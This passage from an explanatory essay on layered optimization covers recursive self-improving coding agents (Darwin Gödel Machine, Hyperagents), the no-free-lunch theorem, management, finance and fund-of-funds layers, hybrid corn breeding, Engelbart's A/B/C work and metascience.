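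Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing on a larger scale. They began with one programming agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent's language model reads the records of its test results and proposes one new feature.
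3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. This was about as good as the score of the best open-source agent of the time whose result the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

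Most of the improvements were practical changes that a human programmer might have made. For example, the agent became able to view part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

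Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have dropped them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. Its results improved at first but soon slowed down. This is the better evidence for self-reference, because the two versions differed only in whether the improver itself could improve.

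Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not change the language model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. People also wrote the instructions for proposing a new feature. The whole design assumed that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at editing itself. That is reasonable for a programming agent but would fail for most others, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not help an agent rewrite its own code.

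### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents*, which Jenny Zhang also led, removes the handwritten instructions. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can change itself too.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried this on two tasks that have little to do with programming skill. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. In the other, it wrote the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

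| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unchanged | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the improver frozen | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Making the improver editable clearly helped, since the version with a frozen improver did much worse. The editable version's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is too small to be sure of with five runs. The zeros for paper review are misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format.

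A further experiment tested whether the improver itself had got better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their improvers, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They also swapped the parts around:

| Improver | Starting task agent | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
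| Original | From earlier runs | 0.10 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.62 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improver. It had written itself a score tracker and a memory for lessons, including a note that one round of changes had made it far too lenient in accepting papers. This is strong evidence that a system can get better at improving things and apply that skill to a new task.

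The result looks less impressive in a longer run. With 200 rounds and an improver that could keep editing itself, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.64 and a fresh one reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier experience gave the experienced hyperagents a head start but may not have raised their final score. In all these experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

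Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from a purely random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon produced variants of a well-known formula that gives extra chances to options with few trials. Their rules had an average score of 0.491 across both tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there was no sign that the system could beat a good human design at this level. The tests and the language model stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, and they claim only to have moved it outward.

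Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, asked more directly whether an improved agent makes a better improver. Their company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing a research agent by hand. They had that agent rewrite a simpler one 99 times over eight days, and kept each rewrite that beat the best score so far on data hidden from the agent being rewritten. Seven rewrites passed, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the hand-built agent on the same tasks.

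They then gave the job of rewriting to an agent that the process had produced about halfway through. They called this the ignition test, because self-improvement can accelerate only if the improved agents are also better at making improvements. Over three runs of 50 rounds each, the new agent brought the average score to 0.780 and the hand-built agent to 0.782. The new agent needed about 20 rounds to get near its final score and the hand-built one about 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

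Noise in the scores also makes their fixed rule risky, because a mediocre agent can get a lucky score and become the new best, and every later rewrite then builds on it. The final agent did better than the halfway one on two outside benchmarks and worse on two others, so some of the later gains may have come from lucky scores or been specific to the tasks used for selection.

Other recent designs change how the system chooses which agents to keep. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best agent today may not have the best descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search with a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and lets the tests change along with the agents. Most other designs keep that level fixed. Once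 it can change, somebody or something has to make sure that the new tests are worth passing.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the survey that covers the Red Queen machine, attributes a large share of the gains in the field so far to better engineering rather than recursion. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison at equal budgets in which automatically rewriting an agent's code did not consistently beat giving the original agent more computing time on each task. *Dalek* also describes an early system called STOP, in which a program for improving code received its own code as input. The results improved from round to round with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models. Self-improvement of this kind therefore seems to need a model that is already good enough to make more useful changes than harmful ones.

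### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over every possible objective, all search methods that never test the same possibility twice do equally well with a given number of tests. This result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to undermine the idea of improving optimizers.

Suppose a baker has three recipes, each of which will sell either well or badly. There are eight possible combinations, and the theorem gives them equal weight. Whichever recipe she tries first, the result leaves four combinations possible, and each of the other two recipes sells well in two of them. The first result therefore doesn't help her choose the second recipe, and no rule for choosing it is better on average than any other.

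Adding a manager, or an owner above the manager, would not help. Together they are still one method of deciding which recipe to test next, so the theorem applies to them too. No number of levels can therefore produce an optimizer that is better than the others at every possible problem.

Higher levels can still help in practice, because nearly all of the objectives the theorem averages over have no pattern, while real problems often do. In a real bakery, 500 and 505 grams of water make almost the same loaf, so testing one recipe helps predict the results of similar ones. When real problems share patterns like this, a higher level can learn them from some problems and use them on others. The theorem also counts only the number of tests, so it leaves out any gain from reducing the resources each test takes.

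What an upper level learns may fail, or even do harm, on problems with different patterns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine only on Python exercises. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python than one that had evolved on several languages, but worse at the other languages. It was still far better at those languages than the starting agent, so most of what it had learned was general.

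Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a different kind of limit. However often a system revises its own improver, it can never solve a problem that would be unsolvable with its resources even given unlimited time and memory. This is a very weak restriction, because an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can already compute anything that is computable. The result does not bound how fast a system can improve, and Lu does not claim that it limits practical improvement.

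Lu's work on testing matters more for whoever has to choose the top level. Suppose a system has to learn a hidden rule about whole numbers. The rule uses some of a number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if an odd number of those digits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The system tests 3, 5 and 6 and gets 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers, one that uses the last two digits and one that uses only the third from the end, and they give different answers for the number 1. Somebody who knows what kind of rule it is can test 1, 2 and 4 instead, which is enough to determine the answer for every number. But Lu shows that no general procedure can take arbitrary candidate programs and always find which tests would be enough to tell them apart.

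## Markets, firms and investors as layers of optimizers

Nobody designed the stack of optimizers in a market economy, and researchers can't remove one of its layers to see what happens, as they can with a gradient tower. Instead, they can sometimes improve a layer in some firms and not in others, or compare what customers pay for a layer with what they get from it.

### From the loom to the pension fund

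In a company that weaves cotton cloth, work routines include how a worker threads a loom and how often a mechanic services it. The layers above improve these routines. A routine becomes an optimizer only when the people doing it experiment, as when a weaver loosens the threads a little and keeps the change if fewer of them snap. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Layer | What it varies | Main signal | Time to get an answer | How it tends to fail |
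|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Details of a routine | Snapped threads, faults in the cloth | Minutes to days | They see only their own machines |
| Managers | Routines, and how workers revise them | Defects, stoppages, output | Weeks to months | They collect figures without using them, or pursue measures of their own |
| Owners and boards | Managers | Profit, share price | Years | They mistake luck for skill, or keep a relative in the job |
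| Funds | Which firms they hold or finance | Returns compared with the market | Years to decades | They charge for luck |
| Allocators, such as pension funds | Funds | Funds' records after fees | Decades | They chase past winners and add fees |

Owners have a harder job than managers, because a chief executive's decisions are too varied to score one at a time. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen argues that there may be no better way to reward executives than to tie their pay to the share price, even though they will sometimes gain from things they had nothing to do with.

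A fund manager's results contain even more luck. Suppose her fund's true advantage over the market is 2 percentage points a year on average, but chance moves its result up or down by about 6 points in a typical year. Over *n* years, the chance part of her average shrinks to about 6/√*n*. A common standard for ruling out luck requires the advantage to be twice that size, which takes 36 years. An allocator can't wait that long, but shorter winning records often happen by chance. Of 1,000 funds with no skill and an even chance of beating the market each year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row.

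The layers above the firm also change things less directly. Branwen calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers that others have to think up, mostly inside firms, which run largely on orders. A manager can tell a weaver what to do differently. A fund that sells its shares in a badly run mill to another investor tells the mill very little about what is wrong and leaves it with as much money as before. The sale affects the mill only later, if a lower share price makes it harder for the mill to raise money or easier for somebody to take it over.

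### Winter's orders of capability

Business scholars number these layers differently. Winter (2003), in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities*, starts with the zero-order capabilities that let a firm make a living in the short term, such as weaving and selling its usual cloth. First-order capabilities, which he calls dynamic, can extend, change or create zero-order ones. His main example is product development. A second-order capability would improve how the firm develops products, and there can be higher orders still.

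Winter's numbering doesn't quite match the levels in the bakery. Baking is zero-order, and the baker's testing of recipes is first-order. The manager's work on how to test recipes is second-order, so a firm starts to optimize an optimizer at second order.

Winter defines a capability as a high-level routine, or a collection of routines, that gives managers a set of options for producing a significant kind of output. By a routine he means behaviour that people have learned and repeat in much the same way. A manager who once thinks of a better way to test recipes has worked at the second level, but the bakery has no second-order capability unless such improvements happen regularly.

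Explaining a firm's success by its capabilities leads to a regress. A mill may do well because it is good at developing new cloth, until a rival gets better at learning how to develop cloth. In *How Valuable are Organizational Capabilities?*, Collis (1994) argued that capabilities can erode and competitors can find substitutes for them, but the greatest threat is a higher-order capability, such as "learning to learn". Because a still higher-order capability could overtake that one, he concluded that a capability's value depends on its context and that strategy researchers will never find the ultimate source of lasting advantage.

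Winter agreed that anyone can extend the hierarchy on paper, but replied that every standing capability costs money to build and maintain. A firm can often manage without one by improvising, which he calls ad hoc problem solving. Suppose a mill's design team costs $100,000 a year and makes each product change $10,000 cheaper than improvising would. The team is worth having only if the mill changes its products more than ten times a year. A mill that weaves fashion fabrics might need the team, while one that weaves plain white sheets would do better to improvise. A second-order capability has to pass the same test, and it can't save more than the firm spends on first-order work plus the value that work fails to deliver.

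Winter's reply explains why a firm with fewer orders of capability can beat one with more. It doesn't remove Collis's regress, because a change in the market could make a higher order worth its cost at any time. Nor does it show that firms stop adding orders at the right point. If they usually did, outsiders looking at a large, long-established company should rarely find a cheap change to how it is managed that pays for itself within a year.

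### The Indian weaving trial

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) reported a randomized trial in which outsiders did that. It covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The firms were 20 years old on average and had about 270 employees each, which put them in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by size.

These plants had plenty of information and made little use of it. Of the plants due to get the full treatment, 93% recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% monitored the defects daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

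Consultants from an international firm first spent a month studying each plant in the experiment, then gave it a detailed report and recommendations based on 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. After that, the control plants got only light advice, while the treatment plants got four more months of help putting the recommendations into practice. The trial therefore measured the added value of helping plants follow good advice they had already received.

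The treatment plants raised their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points and the control plants by 12. The treatment plants' output rose by 9.4% and their productivity by about 17% in the first year, relative to the control plants. The cloth had fewer defects, the looms stopped less often, and the plants kept less stock. The researchers estimated that this added $325,000 a year to each plant's profit. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting would have cost a plant about $250,000 at market prices, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

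Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. The control plants received a report on what to change but changed much less than the treated plants, so the firms must have lacked more than recommendations. Many directors doubted the recommendations at first. The consultants often began with an easy change in one part of a factory and extended it once it had produced results. The directors probably lacked evidence that the practices would work in their own plants.

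Among the 38 practices, regular loom maintenance is zero-order in Winter's terms because it is part of making cloth, while a daily meeting to find the causes of defects is a simple first-order capability. When the consultants set up such meetings, they were doing second-order work, which the plants got for five months without having to maintain a permanent capability. The trial can't separate the gains from the zero-order and first-order practices, but it is evidence against the view, which Winter attributes to some of his colleagues, that dynamic capabilities are "born, not made".

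### What was left nine years later

The same team went back in 2017, and all 17 firms took part again. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, give these averages for the share of the 38 practices in use:

| Plants in the experiment | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their gain and the control plants about two-thirds. After allowing for where each plant started, the gap between the groups was about 20 percentage points in both 2011 and 2017. Before the visit, seven members of the research and consulting teams had each predicted the scores, and on average they expected larger drops.

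Every treatment plant improved between 2008 and 2011 but then slipped back. Under one theory of management, often associated with Toyota, the plants should have kept adding practices, because good systems for measuring and correcting problems are supposed to set off a cycle of continuous improvement.

Labour productivity nevertheless seems to have held up. By 2017, treatment firms had 51% more looms per employee than if they had followed the same path as the control firms. A worker can look after more looms when the looms break down less often, so the industry commonly uses this ratio as a stand-in for productivity. The researchers could not afford to collect detailed output figures again, so they used a 2011 survey of 113 local firms to convert looms per employee into output per worker, which gave an estimated gain of 35%.

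The estimated effect on looms per employee grew over time even as plants dropped practices. Bloom and colleagues suggest that some of the dropped practices may have been harmful, or that the original changes helped people keep learning. The growth could also be chance, since data from 17 firms can't rule out a constant effect. Bloom and colleagues also cite a study by Michela Giorcelli that gives some support to the idea that the gains lasted. It looked at management training in Italy after the Second World War and found productivity gains of about 15% after one year and 31% after ten.

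Why plants drop practices matters for any stack that depends on people. Between 2011 and 2017 the treatment plants dropped about 17% of the practices, and managers and directors attributed well over half of these losses to the arrival of a new plant manager. Another common cause was directors becoming too busy with other business. Practices that needed daily attention, such as meetings about defects, were among the most likely to be dropped. Fourteen of the 38 practices, including preventive maintenance and a system for recording each type of defect, survived at every plant that had adopted them. This pattern roughly fits Winter's argument about the cost of standing capabilities, although plants also kept up their daily production meetings.

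### Owners and competition

Owners can improve management mainly by replacing managers. The follow-up shows that a plant then risks losing whatever the old manager knew and had not yet made a habit for everyone else. The follow-up doesn't test how well owners choose, because the researchers could not trace the managers who had left.

Owners did better at copying practices between their own plants. The treatment firms had five other plants where the consultants did no work, and the directors copied practices to them from the plants that had received help. By 2010, use of the practices at these five plants had risen by 17.5 percentage points, more than the control plants gained from a month with the consultants. By 2017, the two kinds of plant in the treatment firms had nearly the same score (47% and 46%).

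In later years, the treatment firms also hired more consultants of their own, mostly local ones who gave practical advice, such as on fabrics and loom changes. They adopted better marketing practices, which the trial had not covered. This is the best sign in the study that some firms had got better at improving themselves.

Competition between firms did much less. On average, more than 100 other plants in the area did not change their management practices between 2008 and 2011. The researchers found no control firm that said it had learned from a treatment firm, though control firms did copy some practices from companies outside the experiment. In their 2013 paper, they wrote that competition had not forced badly managed firms to close, because limits on managers' time seemed to stop business from moving to better ones. At each of the 17 firms, the directors came from one family and the managing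 director was the largest shareholder, so no independent board could replace him.

One treatment firm was closing when the team came back. Its owner had died without close male relatives to continue the business, and his widow was selling up. The site was worth more as housing than as a mill. The closure was a kind of selection, but it didn't depend on how well the mill was managed. A single closure proves little, and competition may work faster in other industries and countries. Still, big differences in management can evidently persist in a market for years, even when a plant could make up much of the difference in a few months.

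### What finance charges for choosing

The next layer up includes banks, insurers and brokers as well as funds. They lend savers' money to firms and households, invest it, and trade claims on it. Economists can measure the price of these services as

unit cost = yearly income of the financial sector ÷ value of the assets it handles

If finance earns $20 a year for every $1,000 of loans, shares and other assets it handles, its unit cost is 2%. The financial sector can grow without becoming less efficient if it handles more assets. But computers have made it much cheaper to process information, so one would expect the unit cost to fall.

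In *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2011) studied about 140 years of American data and found that the unit cost of financial intermediation was higher than a century earlier. He suggested that more trading, whose value to society is hard to assess, had cancelled out the gains from information technology. In a 2012 version of the paper, the cost was around 2% of assets a year and had risen over the previous 30 years. Total costs also grew in proportion to assets, so there were no savings from scale.

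The main difficulty is that checking hundreds of small borrowers takes more work per dollar lent than checking one large, well-known company. If lenders take on more small or risky customers, the unit cost can stay the same even as lenders become better at their work. Philippon's adjustment for borrower quality made a substantial difference.

His original series also ended before the 2008 financial crisis, and statistical agencies have since revised some of the underlying data. A later update, *Finance, Productivity and Distribution*, was meant to address both problems. It still concludes that the gains from better information technology have not reached the people who use financial services, and it cites similar unit costs in Germany, France and Britain.

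Rising costs don't seem to be a general rule in finance. Bazot, in *Financial intermediation cost, rents, and productivity*, calculated unit costs for 20 countries from 1970 to 2015 and found that they fell in most of them. Costs were much higher in the 1970s and 1980s, when interest rates were also high, so a series that starts then is more likely to show a fall. For all the countries combined, costs fell only slightly, despite 45 years of rapid progress in computing.

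None of these figures measure how well lenders and investors choose firms. Suppose lenders spend an extra $5 on checking where to put $1,000, and the firms they pick then earn $60 with it instead of $50. Society gains $5 overall, but the unit-cost series shows only the $5 increase in spending. To find out whether the layer improves the firms below it, researchers would need to compare firms that received money with similar ones that didn't.

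The economist William Sharpe argued in 1991 that arithmetic limits what funds that pick shares can do for their clients as a group. Suppose the whole stock market returns 7% in a year. Investors who hold a slice of the whole market through index funds get 7% before fees. The remaining investors together hold the same mix of shares, so they also average 7% before fees. If index funds charge 0.1% and share-pickers charge 1%, the average client of a share-picker gets 6% and the index investor gets 6.9%. One fund can still beat the market at other investors' expense. Share-pickers may help firms by moving prices closer to what each firm is worth, but index investors share in that benefit without paying for the research.

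### Paying someone to choose the funds

A fund of funds collects money from investors and divides it among other funds, usually hedge funds. It charges a fee for choosing them, on top of the fees the hedge funds charge. For example, a hedge fund might take 2% of the money it manages and 20% of any gain that remains. If its investments earn 10%, it takes 2 points and then 1.6, leaving 6.4%. A fund of funds that takes another 1% and then 10% of the remaining gain leaves its investors with about 4.9%. To match the 6.4% they would have earned by investing in the hedge fund directly, it has to find hedge funds whose investments earn about 12.1% before fees.

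Fees on gains create a further cost when some funds win and others lose. Suppose a fund of funds puts $50 into each of two hedge funds, and one gains $10 while the other loses $10. The investor has broken even before fees, but the winning fund still takes 20% of its gain, or $2. A single company that ran both strategies could offset the loss against the gain and charge no fee on gains.

In 2004 the finance researchers Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Bing Liang reported that individual hedge funds had higher returns after fees than funds of funds, both in absolute terms and relative to risk. The true gap is probably smaller than it appears, because hedge funds choose whether to report their results and failing ones often stop, whereas a fund of funds that has invested in a failing fund has to count the loss.

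William Fung, David Hsieh, Narayan Naik and Tarun Ramadorai studied funds of funds from 1995 to 2004 and found that some allocators had skill. The average fund of funds earned more than its risks could explain in only one period, October 1998 to March 2000, but a minority did so consistently. Investors gave these better funds more money, which made it harder for them to keep up their results. Investors can therefore choose good allocators to some extent, but putting more money with them reduces some of their advantage.

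The best-known comparison is a bet between the investor Warren Buffett, who chose an index fund of large American companies, and the asset manager Protégé Partners, which chose five funds of funds. Over the ten years from the start of 2008, the index fund gained about 126%, while the best of the five gained about 88% and the worst about 3%. The result is weaker evidence about the allocators' skill than it seems, because American shares did very well in that decade and hedge funds often hold investments that rise and fall less than shares do. Even a perfect allocator might have lost the bet.

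The evidence for improvement is strongest at the layer closest to production. A randomized trial shows that better management methods raise a plant's productivity and suggests that owners can spread them to their other plants. Funds may well help firms by directing money to the better ones, but the figures on cost can't show it. Clients who pay for share-picking do worse on average than those who don't. Of these layers, the average fund of funds looks most like one that mainly collects fees. It may still suit investors who have too little money to enter hedge funds directly or to spread it among several, but they are paying for access and lower risk and have little reason to expect a better choice of funds.

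## Research on how to do research

Most research aims to improve things like crops, drugs or machines, but some improves how other people do research. Economists have closely measured one such case, corn breeding. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how hybrid seed spread through the United States and called the breakthrough behind it "an invention of a method of inventing".

### One breeding method, many kinds of corn

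Corn plants in a field pollinate one another at random. A farmer who saves seed from his best ears knows which plant was the mother but not which was the father, so he can't repeat a good combination. The hybrid method lets breeders make the same combination again whenever they want:

1. Pollinate each plant with its own pollen for four or more years, and throw out the poor ones. This produces inbred lines, whose plants are nearly identical but weak.
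2. Cross two unrelated inbred lines. The offspring regain their vigour, and some crosses do markedly better than ordinary corn.
3. Cross two of those crosses with each other to make seed for farmers.
4. Test the results on local land and keep the best.

The plant breeder G. H. Shull suggested crossing inbred lines in 1908, but the seed had to grow on a weak inbred plant, which made it scarce and expensive. Donald Jones, at the Connecticut experiment station, solved this in 1918 by adding the third step, the double cross, in which the seed grows on a vigorous hybrid. The extra step also gives breeders far more crosses to choose from. With 20 inbred lines, a breeder can make 190 single crosses and 14,535 double crosses.

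No hybrid was best everywhere. The length of the growing season depends mainly on latitude, so a hybrid was more likely to do well east or west of its home than north or south of it. The Southeast also had insects and diseases that breeders further north didn't face. Breeders therefore had to develop hybrids separately for each area. As Evenson and Kislev (2005) point out, the method did not by itself give anyone a usable variety.

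Griliches described the spread in each area with an S-shaped curve:

*P* = *K* / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + *bt*)</sup>)

Here *P* is the share of corn land planted with hybrids at time *t*, *K* is the final share, *b* is the speed of the change, and *a* determines when it happens. The table gives his estimates for four states, with *b* converted into years.

| State | Hybrids reach a tenth of their final share | Years to go from 12% to 88% of it | Final share of corn land |
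|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 6 | 100% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8 | 80% |

Good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s, so Griliches (1960), in a later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against concluding that southern farmers were slow to recognize their value. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where farmers grew the most corn. Public experiment stations also mattered, because they gave companies free research results and breeding stock. The stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the 1940s.

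Evenson and Kislev treat plant breeding as a search, which helps to explain why a better method can help so much. Suppose each cross a breeder tests adds a random amount to the yield, averaging one bushel per acre, with small gains common and large ones rare (an exponential distribution). On average, the best of 10 crosses adds 2.9 bushels, the best of 100 adds 5.2, and the best of 1,000 adds 7.5. Each tenfold increase in testing adds only about 2.3 bushels. If a new method doubles the average gain per cross, the best of 10 adds 5.9 bushels, more than the best of 100 under the old method.

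Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* disputes the credit economists give them, arguing that money and effort moved into hybrids and breeders in effect abandoned every other approach. If so, the 15–20% figure compares hybrids with varieties that breeders had stopped trying to improve. Griliches's data show why hybrids spread where and when they did, but not what ordinary breeding would have achieved with the same money.

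### Romer's meta-ideas

Inventions like this are examples of what the economist Paul Romer calls meta-ideas, which he defines in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* as ideas about how to support the production and transmission of other ideas. One of his examples is the modern patent, which he credits to seventeenth-century Britain. The others, which he credits to North Americans, are the research university, the agricultural extension service (which brings new methods to farmers), and competitive, peer-reviewed grants for basic research.

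Romer thinks people badly underestimate how many ideas remain to be found. To illustrate, he calculates that chemists could make about 330 billion compounds by mixing four elements in simple proportions, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. But his method counts each recipe 24 times, once for every order in which the four elements can be listed. The correct figure is about 13.5 billion, which is still far too many to try one by one, since testing them at the same rate would take 37,000 years.

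Finding ideas also needs support because everyone can use an idea at once and the finder gets only a small part of the benefit. Romer paid $1,000 per million transistors for his computer's memory in 1985 and less than $10 in 2005, though he had not helped pay for the research that lowered the price.

Patents and grants each fix part of this problem, but each also distorts what people work on. In *Metascience 101*, a podcast series from the think tank Institute for Progress, the economist Heidi Williams explains how patents distort drug research. A patent lasts 20 years, and a company has to file for it before starting clinical trials. If the trials take two years, the company has 18 years left to sell the drug without competition, but if they take 18 years, it has only two. The patent system therefore steers companies away from drugs that take a long time to test, however much patients need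 them. Williams and her colleagues compared cancers that need trials of different lengths, and estimated that shorter trials would lead to many more drugs and save many years of life.

Romer's term covers more than meta-optimization. It includes grants that only pay for more experiments, which add trials without changing how they are chosen. A new rule for deciding which experiments get money is meta-optimization, because it changes how the search works. Romer called it a safe prediction that the leading country of this century will be the one that finds a better way to support new ideas in the private sector. That is plausible, but it would be hard to test even in hindsight, because countries differ in so many other ways.

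### Engelbart's A, B and C work

Douglas Engelbart wanted organizations to work deliberately on getting better at improving. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), he divided their work into three kinds. The organization's main job is A work, improving how people do A work is B work, and improving how people do B work is C work. In a hospital, treating patients is A work, and introducing a checklist for surgeons might be B work. C work might be finding a better way to test changes like the checklist on a few wards before adopting them everywhere.

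Engelbart argued that money spent on A gives a single boost, money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a day. If B work adds two patients a day each year, the hospital treats 120 a day after ten years. If C work also raises the yearly gain by one each year, from two in the first year to 11 in the tenth, it treats 165.

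Engelbart called these effects single and double compounding, but the hospital's gains only add up, like the distance covered by an accelerating car. Compounding in the usual sense requires gains to feed back into the work that produces them. Engelbart's scheme does include such feedback, because the C group uses its own results to improve C work as well as B work. This is a closed loop, in the terms of the bakery example, and it is also why the scheme doesn't need a D level.

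The loop works only if C work produces something C workers can use. Engelbart thought it usually could, because all three kinds of work depend on the same basic skills, such as spotting needs, designing solutions and passing on lessons. He therefore wanted organizations to start with tools and habits for sharing knowledge. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, points out that a team developing better software for teamwork can use it to work better, while a team developing better ways of ranching cattle can't use them in its own work.

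His laboratory at SRI, a research institute in California, tried to work this way. The team produced the computer mouse, and it also built hyperlinks more than two decades before the web and used them to keep track of its own work. This shows that a talented group can benefit from its own tools, but no comparable group worked without them, so nobody knows how much the feedback contributed to the laboratory's results.

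For work outside his own laboratory, Engelbart offered examples but no measurements. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) pointed to the industrial quality movement, in which even competing companies shared benchmarks and lessons, and to the relatively small sum that the US Department of Defense spent on what became the Internet. He chose both examples after they had succeeded, and the Internet is a doubtful case of C work because most people use it for other things. The same talk describes his organization's work with a network of disaster-response groups, which still found it very hard to share information between their computer systems. He blamed markets that undervalue radical inventions and designers who care too much about ease of use. The institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* makes a hypothetical comparison between an organization that has a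 C team and one that doesn't.

The Indian weaving trial is better evidence for part of his view, since the consultants' help included some C work and made the plants more productive. But the plants later dropped some of the new practices, when a working feedback loop should have led them to keep adding more.

### Redesigning scientific institutions

Metascience is the study of how science works, and many people in the field also want to redesign scientific institutions. One motive for the field is concern about falling research productivity. But even if productivity were steady, small improvements in how funders spend their money could be worth a lot, because the two main American funders of science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, together spend more than $50 billion a year.

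In *A Vision of Metascience*, Nielsen and Qiu propose a system that would keep producing better social processes for science, meaning better ways of choosing and supporting people to make discoveries. Designers would imagine new processes, researchers would test them, and "metascience entrepreneurs" would try to spread the ones that work. Nielsen and Qiu want outsiders to be able to do this last job, so that change doesn't depend on the people who run the big institutions.

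They offer many possible designs:

- A funder could audit its failures and take drastic action if too few projects fail, since that would suggest it was being too cautious.
- A university could insure young scientists against not getting tenure, so that they could afford to take bigger risks.
- A funder could back proposals that split the reviewers, on the theory that bold ideas attract both very high and very low scores.
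- An endowment of $10 billion could create a new $500 million funder every year.

The last of these, the endowment, is the most relevant to stacked optimizers because it would create new funders for selection to act on. Branwen's objection to treating companies as products of evolution was that a successful company can't copy itself. Creating new funders would partly answer that objection, but the endowment would also need a way to tell which existing funders were worth copying.

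Nielsen and Qiu's best example of successful change comes from psychology. Brian Nosek applied for government grants to study the reliability of research and was turned down, so he paid for the work with speaking fees until private donors funded it. In 2015 he and a large group of colleagues published the results of repeating 100 psychology experiments. Only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Critics had known about the underlying problems for decades, but such a stark result was hard to dismiss, and more psychologists began to register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

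Nielsen and Qiu also cite a study led by John Protzko, in which laboratories that followed the new practices were able to repeat one another's findings. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2023 and retracted it in 2024, partly because the authors had not registered the analyses behind their main claim in advance. The practices may still work, but this study is no longer good evidence that they do.

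Jason Crawford, a former technology founder who writes about the history of progress, puts more weight on competition. He compares science funders with venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. He says scientists typically spend 30–50% of their time on grants, while he spent 10–15% of his time raising money as a founder. He attributes the difference to venture capitalists' situation rather than to greater wisdom. They compete for deals, their survival depends on how their investments do, and they learn the results within five to ten years. Government science funders have few competitors, and their budgets hardly depend on how well they chose in the past.

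Crawford suggests giving science more funders, for example by moving federal money to the 50 states, and awarding more of the money as prizes for work that has already proved valuable. He also wonders whether an AI system that had studied the whole history of research programs could learn to choose better than people do.

His comparison has two weaknesses. As evidence that venture capital has improved, he says that founders now keep more of their companies. Competition for founders would produce that even if investors had become no better at picking companies. He also cites state experiment stations as a success for competition, which he says was key to hybrid corn research. Griliches gives more credit to cooperation, calling the joint breeding program that began in 1925 "very important" because it coordinated the stations' work and let them exchange information and breeding materials freely.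 Having many stations probably helped, but so did sharing their findings.

### What the evidence shows

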